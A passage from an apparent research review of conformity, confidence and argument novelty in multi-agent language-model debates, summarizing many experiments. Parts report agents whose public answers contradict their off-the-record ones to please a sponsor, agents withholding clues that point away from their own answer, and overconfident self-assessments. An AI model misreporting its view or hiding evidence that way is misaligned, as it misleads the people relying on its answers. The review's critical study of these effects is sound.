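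The ability of the model that writes an argument may matter more than the number of models making it. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran debates on five public controversies, such as basic income. GPT-4o served as a neutral judge and picked the most persuasive debater in each turn. When two debaters faced one and all used the same model, the judge sided with the pair between 58% and 72% of the time. A judge choosing among the three at random would side with the pair 67% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the pair's majority swayed the judge, although Choi and colleagues interpret it as conformity to the majority.

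The effect of model ability is more convincing. A lone debater using a stronger model won 66% of the turns against two using a weaker one, about twice the share expected if the judge picked at random. The judge was not told which model each debater used, so its choices must have depended on the text. The stronger model may have argued better or simply written more fluently. Ko and colleagues likewise found that more capable models were better at arguing for wrong answers.

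Length is another possible explanation. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single misleading argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks. On questions about social bias, it fell by 3 to 4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and by about 10 points for the larger Qwen2.5-14B on the versions that stated the relevant facts clearly. But the longer text may also have contained more arguments. The generic text in the one-peer experiment is a better test of length, because it contained no real argument but was about 130 words or word-parts longer than the bare assertion. It made only one of the three models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, which suggests that length alone doesn't reliably persuade models.

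### Choices in sequence without discussion

Agents choosing in sequence are a purer case of exposure to answers alone, because later agents see earlier choices without any explanation. How far they should follow those choices depends on how reliable the choices are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a design in which the right degree of following can be calculated. In one task, a model diagnosing a patient has its own evidence and sees the diagnoses of up to three clinicians, each right two thirds of the time. Three matching diagnoses should multiply the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 8 if the clinicians judged independently, but only by 2 if the second and third followed the first.

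Agents in a long sequence seldom know how much copying contributed to the counts they see. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 48 newly written songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent looked at the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups of agents, called worlds, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and in one world they saw no counts. Each world with counts had 720 agents. The researchers ran eight such worlds with the titles in random order and eight with the most popular titles first.

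Counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. They also made success unpredictable, so that a song could do well in one world and badly in another. In all 13 models, when popular titles were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. On average, the models' recommendations moved about four times as far from their independent choices as people's choices had in an earlier experiment under similar conditions, and about nine times as far when the order was random. This comparison is rough because the people listened to real recordings and chose how many to sample.

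Some of this herding may involve no change of opinion. Each agent read the lyrics of only four songs and could recommend only those. If it used the counts to decide what to read, it would skip unpopular songs however good they were. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 songs, the effects became smaller but did not disappear.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when popular titles came first. But models that herded less did not reliably recover from a bad start. In the human experiment, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, while the models' later choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others.

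Such cascades depend on how an agent responds to the number of others who have made a choice, and an experimenter can measure that response one agent at a time. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured it in agents deciding whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. The measured response predicted how far a post would spread through a network, including the number of initial sharers at which it took off. Measurements that ignored the number of contacts failed to predict this. The response also varied with the post's content, so even these agents did not respond to the number of sharers alone.

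## Whether model debates bring in new arguments

Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasons moved models more than their answers alone did. Persuasive arguments theory also requires the reasons to be new to the listener, and they may not be new to a copy of the same model.

Suppose three agents each think of five arguments, and each agent already has a share s of any peer's arguments. Its two peers can give it at most 2 × 5 × (1 - s) new ones, which is one if s is 0.9 and six if s is 0.4. If four out of five new arguments favour the side the agent already leans towards, that side's lead grows by up to 0.6 arguments when s is 0.9 and up to 3.6 when s is 0.4.

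The theory therefore predicts that new arguments will cause little shift among copies of one model reading the same material. They should cause more shift in panels whose members read different documents, and in panels of different models if those models think of different arguments. The shift doesn't have to be polarization, because new arguments against a group's initial leaning would move it back towards neutral or past it.

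### How much models' arguments overlap

Models from different developers tend to make the same arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by five developers' models with essays people wrote for 195 New York Times debates. They found no close match in the same debate for 65.3% of the people's main arguments, compared with 3.4% of the models', counting one typical argument per model. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

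When asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a single model covered 50% to 55% of the main arguments people had made, and the five models together covered 73.9%. Some of the increase comes from having five times as many essays. The models also wrote alone, so the figures measure what they could bring to a debate rather than what they would say in one.

Copies of one model can differ more than these results suggest. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, gave five copies of GPT-4o-mini different personas and had them discuss 40 short news items. They split each agent's text into single claims, and another model judged how closely the agents' claims matched and whether the agents took the same view of them. A score of 1 means all the agents make the same claims and agree about them. The average score was about 0.36 before the agents read each other's work.

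So these copies did add new claims to the debate. But the task left a lot of room for speculation, since the agents had to suggest causes, consequences and responses, and around 90% of their claims went beyond the news item. A new but speculative claim isn't necessarily a good reason to change one's mind.

Models have less to add when the task is narrower. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a document supported a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. They argued independently in the first round and read each other's arguments before the second. Ji measured novelty as the distance in meaning between a second-round argument and everything the copies had written in the first round, with 0 meaning no difference. Over about 61,000 observations, the median was 0.068, and only 5% were above 0.347.

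This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring new arguments in a debate, but it measures whether the second round added anything to the group's pool, while the theory is about whether a peer's first-round argument was new to the agent that read it. Second-round arguments were further from the agent's own first argument (a median distance of 0.145) than from the first round as a whole. That could mean agents picked up points from their peers, but comparing an argument with more text usually gives a closer match anyway.

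Ji distinguishes "evidence expansion", in which a later round adds evidence or an independent inference, from "recalibration", in which agents apply a different threshold to the same evidence. The low novelty favours recalibration. Ji also points to changes in the kinds of errors. On one test, for example, a panel accepted more of the supported claims than a single agent did and rejected about as many of the unsupported ones. This is weaker evidence, because the single agent ran a different model, GPT-5 mini.

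### Facts that drop out of a discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* tracks facts through discussions of news stories and moral disputes. The researchers used GPT-5 to break each case into at most 15 short facts and mark those that could affect the answer to a yes-or-no question. They gave four agents partly overlapping sets of facts, so the group had every fact but no single agent did. Each agent also received a side to defend. It had to mention all its facts in its first post, then rewrote the post three times, each time after reading other agents' posts. Another model checked which facts each version still contained.

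When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news and could all see each other's posts, the share of critical facts that at least one agent mentioned fell from 100% to 66%, then 44%, then 32%. Across all models and settings, groups lost between about a fifth and three quarters of the critical facts. Discussion seems to have caused much of the loss, since GPT-4.1 agents that worked alone for three rounds lost 19% of the critical facts in the news cases, compared with 68% in discussion.

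The setup made it likely that some facts would be lost, though. An agent in a discussion had to fit several posts' worth of material into a single paragraph. After the first post, the prompts included only the latest posts, not the agent's original facts. Once every agent had left a fact out, no agent could easily bring it back, whereas a person in a meeting might still remember it.

The researchers also report that individual agents lost 61% to 85% of their own critical facts, but their measure counts learning new facts as loss. It divides the number of facts an agent kept by the number it started with or now mentions. An agent that kept its four facts and picked up four from its peers would score 4/8, the same as one that forgot half its facts and learned nothing. The measure therefore can't show how many facts agents learned from each other, which we would need to know to test the theory.

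The agents' yes-or-no positions became more alike in every round as the facts disappeared. But agents told to be stubborn lost facts at roughly the same rate and kept more varied positions, so the loss of facts may not be what made the others agree. Part of the agreement may come from the model itself. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

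Jiang and colleagues found that the way agents exchange information affects how many distinct claims remain. In three of their methods, agents repeatedly saw material pooled from the whole group. The score for shared claims and views rose from 0.36 to 0.63, and the number of distinct claims fell by about 35%. In a fourth method, where agents passed material along separate paths, the score fell to 0.29 and the number of distinct claims rose by about 13%.

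Some claims probably did spread in the pooled groups, as persuasive arguments theory requires. But the score also rises when agents drop claims that nobody else made, and the falling number of distinct claims suggests that some were dropped. The researchers also found that, from one stage to a later one, agents kept 62% to 75% of the content they had each added to the news item, but this figure doesn't measure whether other agents adopted that content.

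### Human and model groups on the same puzzle

Two studies use records of online groups that worked on the Wason selection task to compare models with people. In a typical version, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose something else at first.

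Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 of these groups with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent started from the answer that one participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had posted something, the people all ended with the same answer 51.1% of the time. The agents replaying those groups did so 85.2% of the time in the model's chat setting and 95.6% in its reasoning setting. (Over all 100 groups, the human figure ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts people who never posted.)

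Shao also ran a version in which agents could not see their peers' messages. In the chat setting, all the agents in a group gave the same answer 31% of the time without messages and 87% with them. Agreement on the right answer rose by about 29 percentage points, from 26% to 55%, and agreement on a wrong answer rose by about 27 points, from 5% to 32%. If the messages had worked mainly by supplying good arguments, they should have increased agreement on the right answer much more than agreement on a wrong one, because the puzzle has a provable answer.

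In the reasoning setting, agents already agreed 91% of the time without messages, always on the right answer. They had mostly solved the puzzle for themselves, so their agreement is little evidence that they influenced each other. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words, these groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't run that version with messages hidden, so the agents might have made the same mistake independently.

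The difference between models and people may also depend on the task. When agents replayed five student groups' discussions of the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, they converged less than the students had.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 of the human groups with groups of three small models on similar puzzles. They counted a process loss whenever a group's final average score was below its best member's initial score. This happened more often in the human groups (47.8%) than in the model groups (22% to 41%, depending on the models).

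Model groups nevertheless shared less unique information than human groups. Tak and colleagues counted a card as unique information if only one member had chosen it at the start, and checked whether it ever appeared in an answer submitted during the discussion. These cards almost always appeared in human groups, usually early on, but often never appeared in model groups. The models also followed majorities more and settled sooner. The study tracked cards rather than reasons, but a group is unlikely to hear the reason for choosing a card that nobody mentions.

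Groups whose members all started with wrong answers seemed to improve more when those answers differed. When three models began with the same wrong answer, their average score rose by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 when they began with three different wrong answers. Human groups showed the same pattern, with rises of 0.05 and 0.14. The models that started with identical answers could have improved because of new reasons for a different answer, or just because they attempted the puzzle again.

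### Hidden-profile tasks

In a hidden-profile task, each member holds a fact that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining these facts. In the last row of Stasser and Titus's example, for instance, most of the arguments for the better option are each known to only one person. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models.

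In one of them, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts looks harmless on its own, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

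Such tasks test persuasive arguments theory well for two reasons. Each private fact is certain to be new to the other members, so there is no need to guess what they had already considered. And because the shared facts favour a wrong answer, nearly everyone starts out wrong, and agreement pulls the group one way while the new facts pull it the other way. A group that starts with everyone wrong and ends up right can't have got there by averaging its positions or by trying to go further in the direction it already favoured. (It also hasn't polarized, since it has moved against its initial leaning. The task tests the proposed cause of polarization without producing polarization itself.)

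Across 15 models, groups gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, and was 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

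The models could use the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is strong evidence that new information can move models away from an answer almost all of them prefer. It doesn't show that discussion persuaded them, because an agent with every fact could solve the task alone. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three tasks just mentioned.

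Agents can also favour the group's existing view through what they choose to share. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams hidden-profile tasks in which each agent could post an answer and at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough clues to determine the answer but used them less well.

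Teams were almost never right without enough shared evidence, so their accuracy was roughly the product of two rates:

accuracy ≈ (how often the team shares enough evidence) × (how often it then answers correctly)

A hypothetical team that shares enough evidence 40% of the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time when it does, is right in 36% of cases. A second team that shares enough evidence 70% of the time but then answers correctly only 60% of the time is right in 42% of cases, although it reasons less well. Selective sharing can also polarize a group, because agents that lean one way receive new evidence only for that side.

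### Same-model and mixed panels

The forced-disclosure experiment supports the part of the prediction about different documents. It is harder to test whether different models give each other more new arguments than copies of the same model do, because most comparisons record only whether the group got the right answer, and their results conflict.

Mixed groups often do no better than the best same-model group. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams with five agents from each of two models did worse than the better same-model team in six of eight comparisons. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixtures of small models only occasionally beat the best same-model group. This is a demanding standard, since a weak model can lower a mixed team's score even if it contributes new arguments. Mixed teams did much better in one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*. On hard arithmetic problems, debating teams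 of Llama and Ministral agents were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 39.3% for Llama teams and 20.7% for Ministral teams.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports much larger benefits. Two agents with different models and personas outperformed sixteen identical ones, both when the agents debated and when they only voted. Agents that only vote exchange no arguments, so at least part of the benefit must come from their separate answers.

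Tak and colleagues similarly found that debating groups with more kinds of model improved more on average, but only because they started with more distinct answers. Once the researchers accounted for the number of starting answers, mixing models had no detectable further effect. If different models had also brought better or newer reasons for the same answers, some effect should have remained.

One model can also supply varied starting answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew more answers than they needed from copies of a model and started the debate with those that differed most from each other, which improved on ordinary debate. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, three independent attempts include a correct answer about 49% of the time (1 - 0.8^3), and nine attempts about 87% (1 - 0.8^9). The debate is then more likely to start with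 the right answer among its options, even if the agents are no better at recognizing it.

Mixed panels agree less on questions of value. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), agents represented different values in debates about child welfare and housing policy. Using a different model for each agent reduced the concentration of first choices on one option by 25 and 23 percentage points. This suggests that copies of the same model had agreed partly because of their shared training. It doesn't show that debates in mixed panels contained more new arguments or that these panels shifted further. Debate can still make answers more alike when the models are mixed. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), mixed groups produced less varied creative work when they debated than when they voted.

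Only one of these comparisons, from *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracks facts. The table gives the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned in discussions of news.

| Models in the group | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 only | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 only | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 only | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 | 66% | 46% | 36% |
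| GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 85% | 67% | 60% |

The researchers compared the last two rows and concluded that diversity slows the loss of facts. But Gemini and Qwen kept far more facts than GPT-4.1 when each worked only with copies of itself. The three single-model groups averaged 56% after round 3, so the mixed group's 60% is about what one would expect from its members.

None of these comparisons of same-model and mixed panels measured how many arguments were new to the agents that received them. Ji measured novelty but had no mixed panel, and Kim and colleagues compared different models without a debate. The prediction that mixed panels shift more because their agents receive more new arguments therefore remains untested. The overlap between different developers' models gives some reason to expect only a small difference between mixed and same-model panels.

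A direct test would compare panels made up of copies of one model with panels of different models. Within each type, some panels would give every agent the same documents and others would give each agent different ones. Before any exchange, each agent would list every argument it could produce. The experimenter could then count how many of its peers' arguments were missing from that list. Among agents whose peers gave the same answers, the experimenter could check whether those that received more new arguments shifted further. In the panels with the same documents, any difference between copies and different models would come from the models.

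## Confidence after debate and whether agreement is sincere

Copies of one model reading the same material have little separate evidence to pool, yet they often end a debate confident and unanimous. Their confidence is useful only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Their unanimity may also mean less than it seems, because an agent can switch to the majority's answer without changing its mind.

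### Measuring a model's confidence

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts existing measures of confidence into three families. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, the same way it generates its answer.

Another measure of confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Models write in tokens (words or parts of words), and a long answer has a low probability because many token probabilities are multiplied together. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, correct for this by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.512 therefore scores 0.8. The score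 can be high merely because the model has just written reasoning that leads to that answer.

The last measure is consistency. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same answer eight times, its confidence is 80%. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 100%. The attempts must also be independent, so agreement among agents that have read each other's answers doesn't count.

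A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If it gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

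Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that reports 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its numbers which answers to check. The Brier score captures both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For ten answers of which six are right:

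- 90% on every answer scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.
- 60% on every answer scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- 90% on the right answers and 10% on the wrong ones scores 0.01.

### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

*The Cost of Consensus* compared stated confidence after debate and after reflection in teams of ten copies of a small model. During debates, each copy also saw its peers' stated confidence. The table gives the results after three rounds on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, mathematics and logic.

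| | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after debate | 95.1% | 98.9% | 84.7% |
| Confidence after reflection | 93.5% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy after debate | 59.9% | 59.0% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy after reflection | 62.2% | 63.5% | 42.4% |
| How much surer right agents were than wrong ones, after debate | 1.4 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| The same, after reflection | 4.2 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

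Qwen and Ministral were slightly more confident after debate than after reflection, and less accurate. Llama showed the opposite pattern. The differences in confidence were all below 2 points, so peers hardly affected overall confidence. They had a clearer effect on the confidence gap between right and wrong agents, which was smaller after debate for all three models, both on these questions and on a set of arithmetic problems. Ministral agents ended the debate about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence is nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

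Agreement was also a misleading measure of consistency. On average, 90.1% of the Qwen agents in a team agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after reflection.

These are small, older models, but Ji found a similar problem in panels of GPT-5.5 Chat. Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Debate may have made confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its score on this measure rose from 0.535 to 0.606, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

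Judges' confidence after a debate can help predict whether they are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who had followed a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was above a high threshold. These high-confidence judgments made up 27.6% of the total.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated until they agreed. A model that gave up its answer often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own, and a model that defended its answer did not become less confident after criticism. If both patterns hold, debate would raise the pair's average confidence whether or not the answer they agree on is right. However, the prompts had told the models to be confident, which may partly explain these results.

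Combining the agents' confidence scores can add further overconfidence. If two agents agree and each is 70% sure, a formula that treats them as independent gives about 84%. Elahi and colleagues found that this formula was overconfident after debates because the agents' confidence was no longer independent. To correct for this, they multiplied the combined log-odds by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from questions with known answers. A multiplier of 0.5, for example, brings the two agents' combined confidence back to 70%. The correction improved calibration without changing how answers ranked by confidence.

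Agents can also use each other's confidence as evidence if the experimenter calibrates it first. Lin and Hooi did this in debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. On a general knowledge test, accuracy rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to about 83% with them. Part of the gain could come from settling disagreements by choosing the more confident agent's answer instead of picking at random. But Llama's own final answers also improved, from 76.7% to about 83%.

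### Opponents who both expect to win

Perceived consensus cannot explain a rise in confidence among models arguing opposite sides. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue for and against six policy proposals. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each of its own speeches, a model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The experiment had four versions with 60 debates each, and the bets were private in all but one version.

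| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets on their own chances of winning should add up to about 100. When different models debated each other, their final bets added up to about 167 on average, and in 61.7% of these debates both sides put their chances above 75%. Bets rose by about the same amount whether or not the opponent could see them, so the models were probably not raising them to impress or intimidate their opponents.

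The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% is the most striking, because the prompt had given the models the correct answer, 50%. Some of the rise may come from models moving back up to that answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, despite the instruction, and if both had moved to 50%, that would account for about 2 of the 7 percentage points.

Repeating one's own case is a possible cause, as it seems to be for people in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues. By its last bet, a model had written three speeches for the same side. The assigned role may matter too. The final speech had to compare the two sides' arguments, and a model that has just explained why its side is ahead is likely to bet high next. Models also bet before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so they had always read one more speech for their own side than for the other. That could explain why the bets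 started high, but probably not why they kept rising, since the difference stayed at one speech.

When the prompt asked models to consider why their opponent might win, the bets rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. We would expect this if the models were persuading themselves with one-sided arguments. Persuasive arguments theory could then explain the rise, but the arguments would come from the model itself, not the group. A reflection control, in which a model writes three speeches without an opponent, would show whether having an opponent affects the bets at all.

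The bets were about winning, and a model can expect to win without becoming more confident that the proposal is good. An AI jury judged the debates between different models, but its verdicts were unreliable, so the best evidence of overconfidence is that the two bets can't both be right. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Ji tested a newer model, but the results don't show whether its confidence rose. A better test would use like-minded groups of current models, with a reflection control.

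### What private answers can show

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may believe it, which social psychologists call private acceptance, or may only be going along with it, which they call public compliance. To find out which a model is doing, experimenters send it the discussion in a separate request, ask for its answer and keep the reply out of the discussion. Some also tell the model that nobody else will see its reply. The explanations of why members shift predict different private answers.

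| Why the agent yields | Private answer | If the agent learns that its peers all copied one source |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Changes along with the public answer | Stays changed, if the arguments still seem good |
| Wish for approval | Stays the same | The public answer still conforms |
| Wish to compare well with others | May change, even in private | Stays changed |
| Agreement treated as evidence | Changes along with the public answer | Changes back |

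A gap between an agent's public and private answers is evidence that it changed its public answer to gain approval. If both answers change, the agent may have responded to the arguments or just to the number of peers who agreed.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's public answers often contradicted its off-the-record ones when disagreement was socially risky. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote someone or submit a manuscript. One copy played a person who depended on the other, for example because of a past favour or a coming grant application. At each turn, this agent gave an off-the-record answer and then a public one. The two answers conflicted 39.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% when the prompt didn't add this dependence.

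In one case, the agent publicly supported a promotion to honour its sponsor's influence, but its off-the-record answer was that the evidence was insufficient. The rate of such conflicts ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like public compliance, but here too the models may only be reproducing how people behave in such situations. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record answer as another output for comparison, not as the model's real belief.

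The problem is more serious when the experimenter also assigns the private view. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had groups of 20 agents discuss a policy that 16 of them privately opposed because their prompts told them to. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not oppose it publicly. The prompts also told them that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed this and the suggestion that most others supported the policy, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, YS counted neutral statements as conformity, and asked for private views only before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether any agent later changed its mind.

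Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found instead that private answers changed more than public ones. Groups of ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to keep arguing for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other agents for their answers. In groups with three such agents, the others privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of the turns that followed a false claim, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7% of those turns.

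Some of this gap comes from the method, since agents were asked for an answer in private but not in the discussion. But agents that privately gave the false answer were also less outspoken. They endorsed the false claim in only 34.3% of their turns, while agents that privately gave the true answer rejected it in 61.9% of theirs.

The private question told agents to use both their own knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might only have summarized what others had said. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking the same agents for their own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. They also measured perceived consensus directly by asking what the group had concluded. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

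Perceived consensus may have caused the private changes. An agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when at least five had. But this rise could also have other causes, because agents are more likely to switch on questions they know little about, and they have read the claim more often by the time five others have switched. The process did not need a majority to start. When a single agent argued for the false answer, 44.8% of the others gave it privately at the end.

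These studies suggest that the setting affects whether agents conform more in public or in private. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues penalized disagreement and required a public choice, and their agents conformed more in public. Agents conformed more in private in the study by Huang and colleagues, which had neither condition. A panel's public discussion can therefore make its members seem more or less convinced than their private answers do.

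### When hidden dissent prevents recovery

Mansuri and colleagues used both kinds of answer to model when a group can recover from a wrong majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer with probability c, and then adopts it privately with probability a. Otherwise it states its own answer, and the disagreement that agents see leads them to reconsider. The net rate at which this corrects errors is γ. When almost everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain ground only if correction outweighs adoption:

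(1 - c) × γ > c × a

The group can recover only if c, the fraction of the time that agents hide their disagreement, is below γ / (γ + a). If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.5, the limit is 37.5%. If a is 0.1 instead, the limit rises to 75%. Compliance therefore does less harm when agents privately keep their own answers, because they may still voice them later.

Models that reason before answering hid disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more often. They exceeded their limit under all three sets of instructions, including one to answer honestly. Turning reasoning off reduced private adoption and increased the benefit of discussion. Mansuri and colleagues counted adoption when an agent's public and private answers from the same round both matched the majority, so their data don't show that stating an answer caused the agent to accept it.

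### Reading an unstated premise from activations

A private answer is still something the model writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as which country Marie Curie's birthplace is in. The answer is Poland, and the intermediate step, or "bridge", is Warsaw, which nobody mentions.

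In the main experiment, an agent first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Italy. Just before the agent answered again, the researchers checked whether its activations still contained the bridge.

Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state is likely to lead the model to write. The score is how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, minus how often an unrelated bridge was. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it. The scores below are for agents that gave in to the peers.

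| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in, with first answer visible | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| Gave in, with first answer hidden | 89% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
| Score for the original bridge, first answer visible | 85 points | 22 points | 24 points | 3 points |
| Score for the original bridge, first answer hidden | 43 points | 29 points | 37 points | 25 points |

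So a model can write "Italy" while its activations still point to Warsaw. This happened even when the agent could not see its earlier answer, since it could work out the bridge again from the question. But seeing that answer strongly affected whether Qwen3.5-4B gave in at all.

Ni and Zou then tested whether the bridge could still affect the answer by adding its pattern to the activations of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding an unrelated bridge did this in 8% and 9%, respectively. The method had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and the result for Qwen3.6-27B is less certain.

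An agent with a trace of Warsaw may not believe that the answer is Poland, because someone who had sincerely accepted the others' answer might still think of Warsaw on reading the question. Agents that gave in also had traces of the bridge behind their peers' answer, more than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned. Ni and Zou did not test whether the same agent had both traces at once.

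A missing trace is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. In a separate check, a coordinator told agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. They complied almost every time, so their answers were not sincere, but the score for the original bridge still fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 4 in the other models.

Reading the activations also doesn't reliably recover better answers. When three copies of a model debated freely, Ni and Zou compared a vote based on the activations with a vote on the stated answers. The stated answers were at least as accurate in the first round for all four models, and stayed so for three of them. Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers became much less accurate later, for unclear reasons. The facts in the main experiment were also unusual, because the researchers could use only the 3% to 9% of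 the collection that a model had learned.

Other readings of a model's internal state have similar limits. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activations predicted how strongly a reasoning model leaned towards a wrong answer that a user had suggested. For one model, activations detected this kind of agreement 15.2 points better than the written reasoning did. A model's leaning may therefore not appear in its written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model believes a different answer from the one it gives. The interrupted answers that Batra and colleagues collected showed what an agent was about to answer with its peers' messages in view, so they can't show whether the agent was only going along with its peers.

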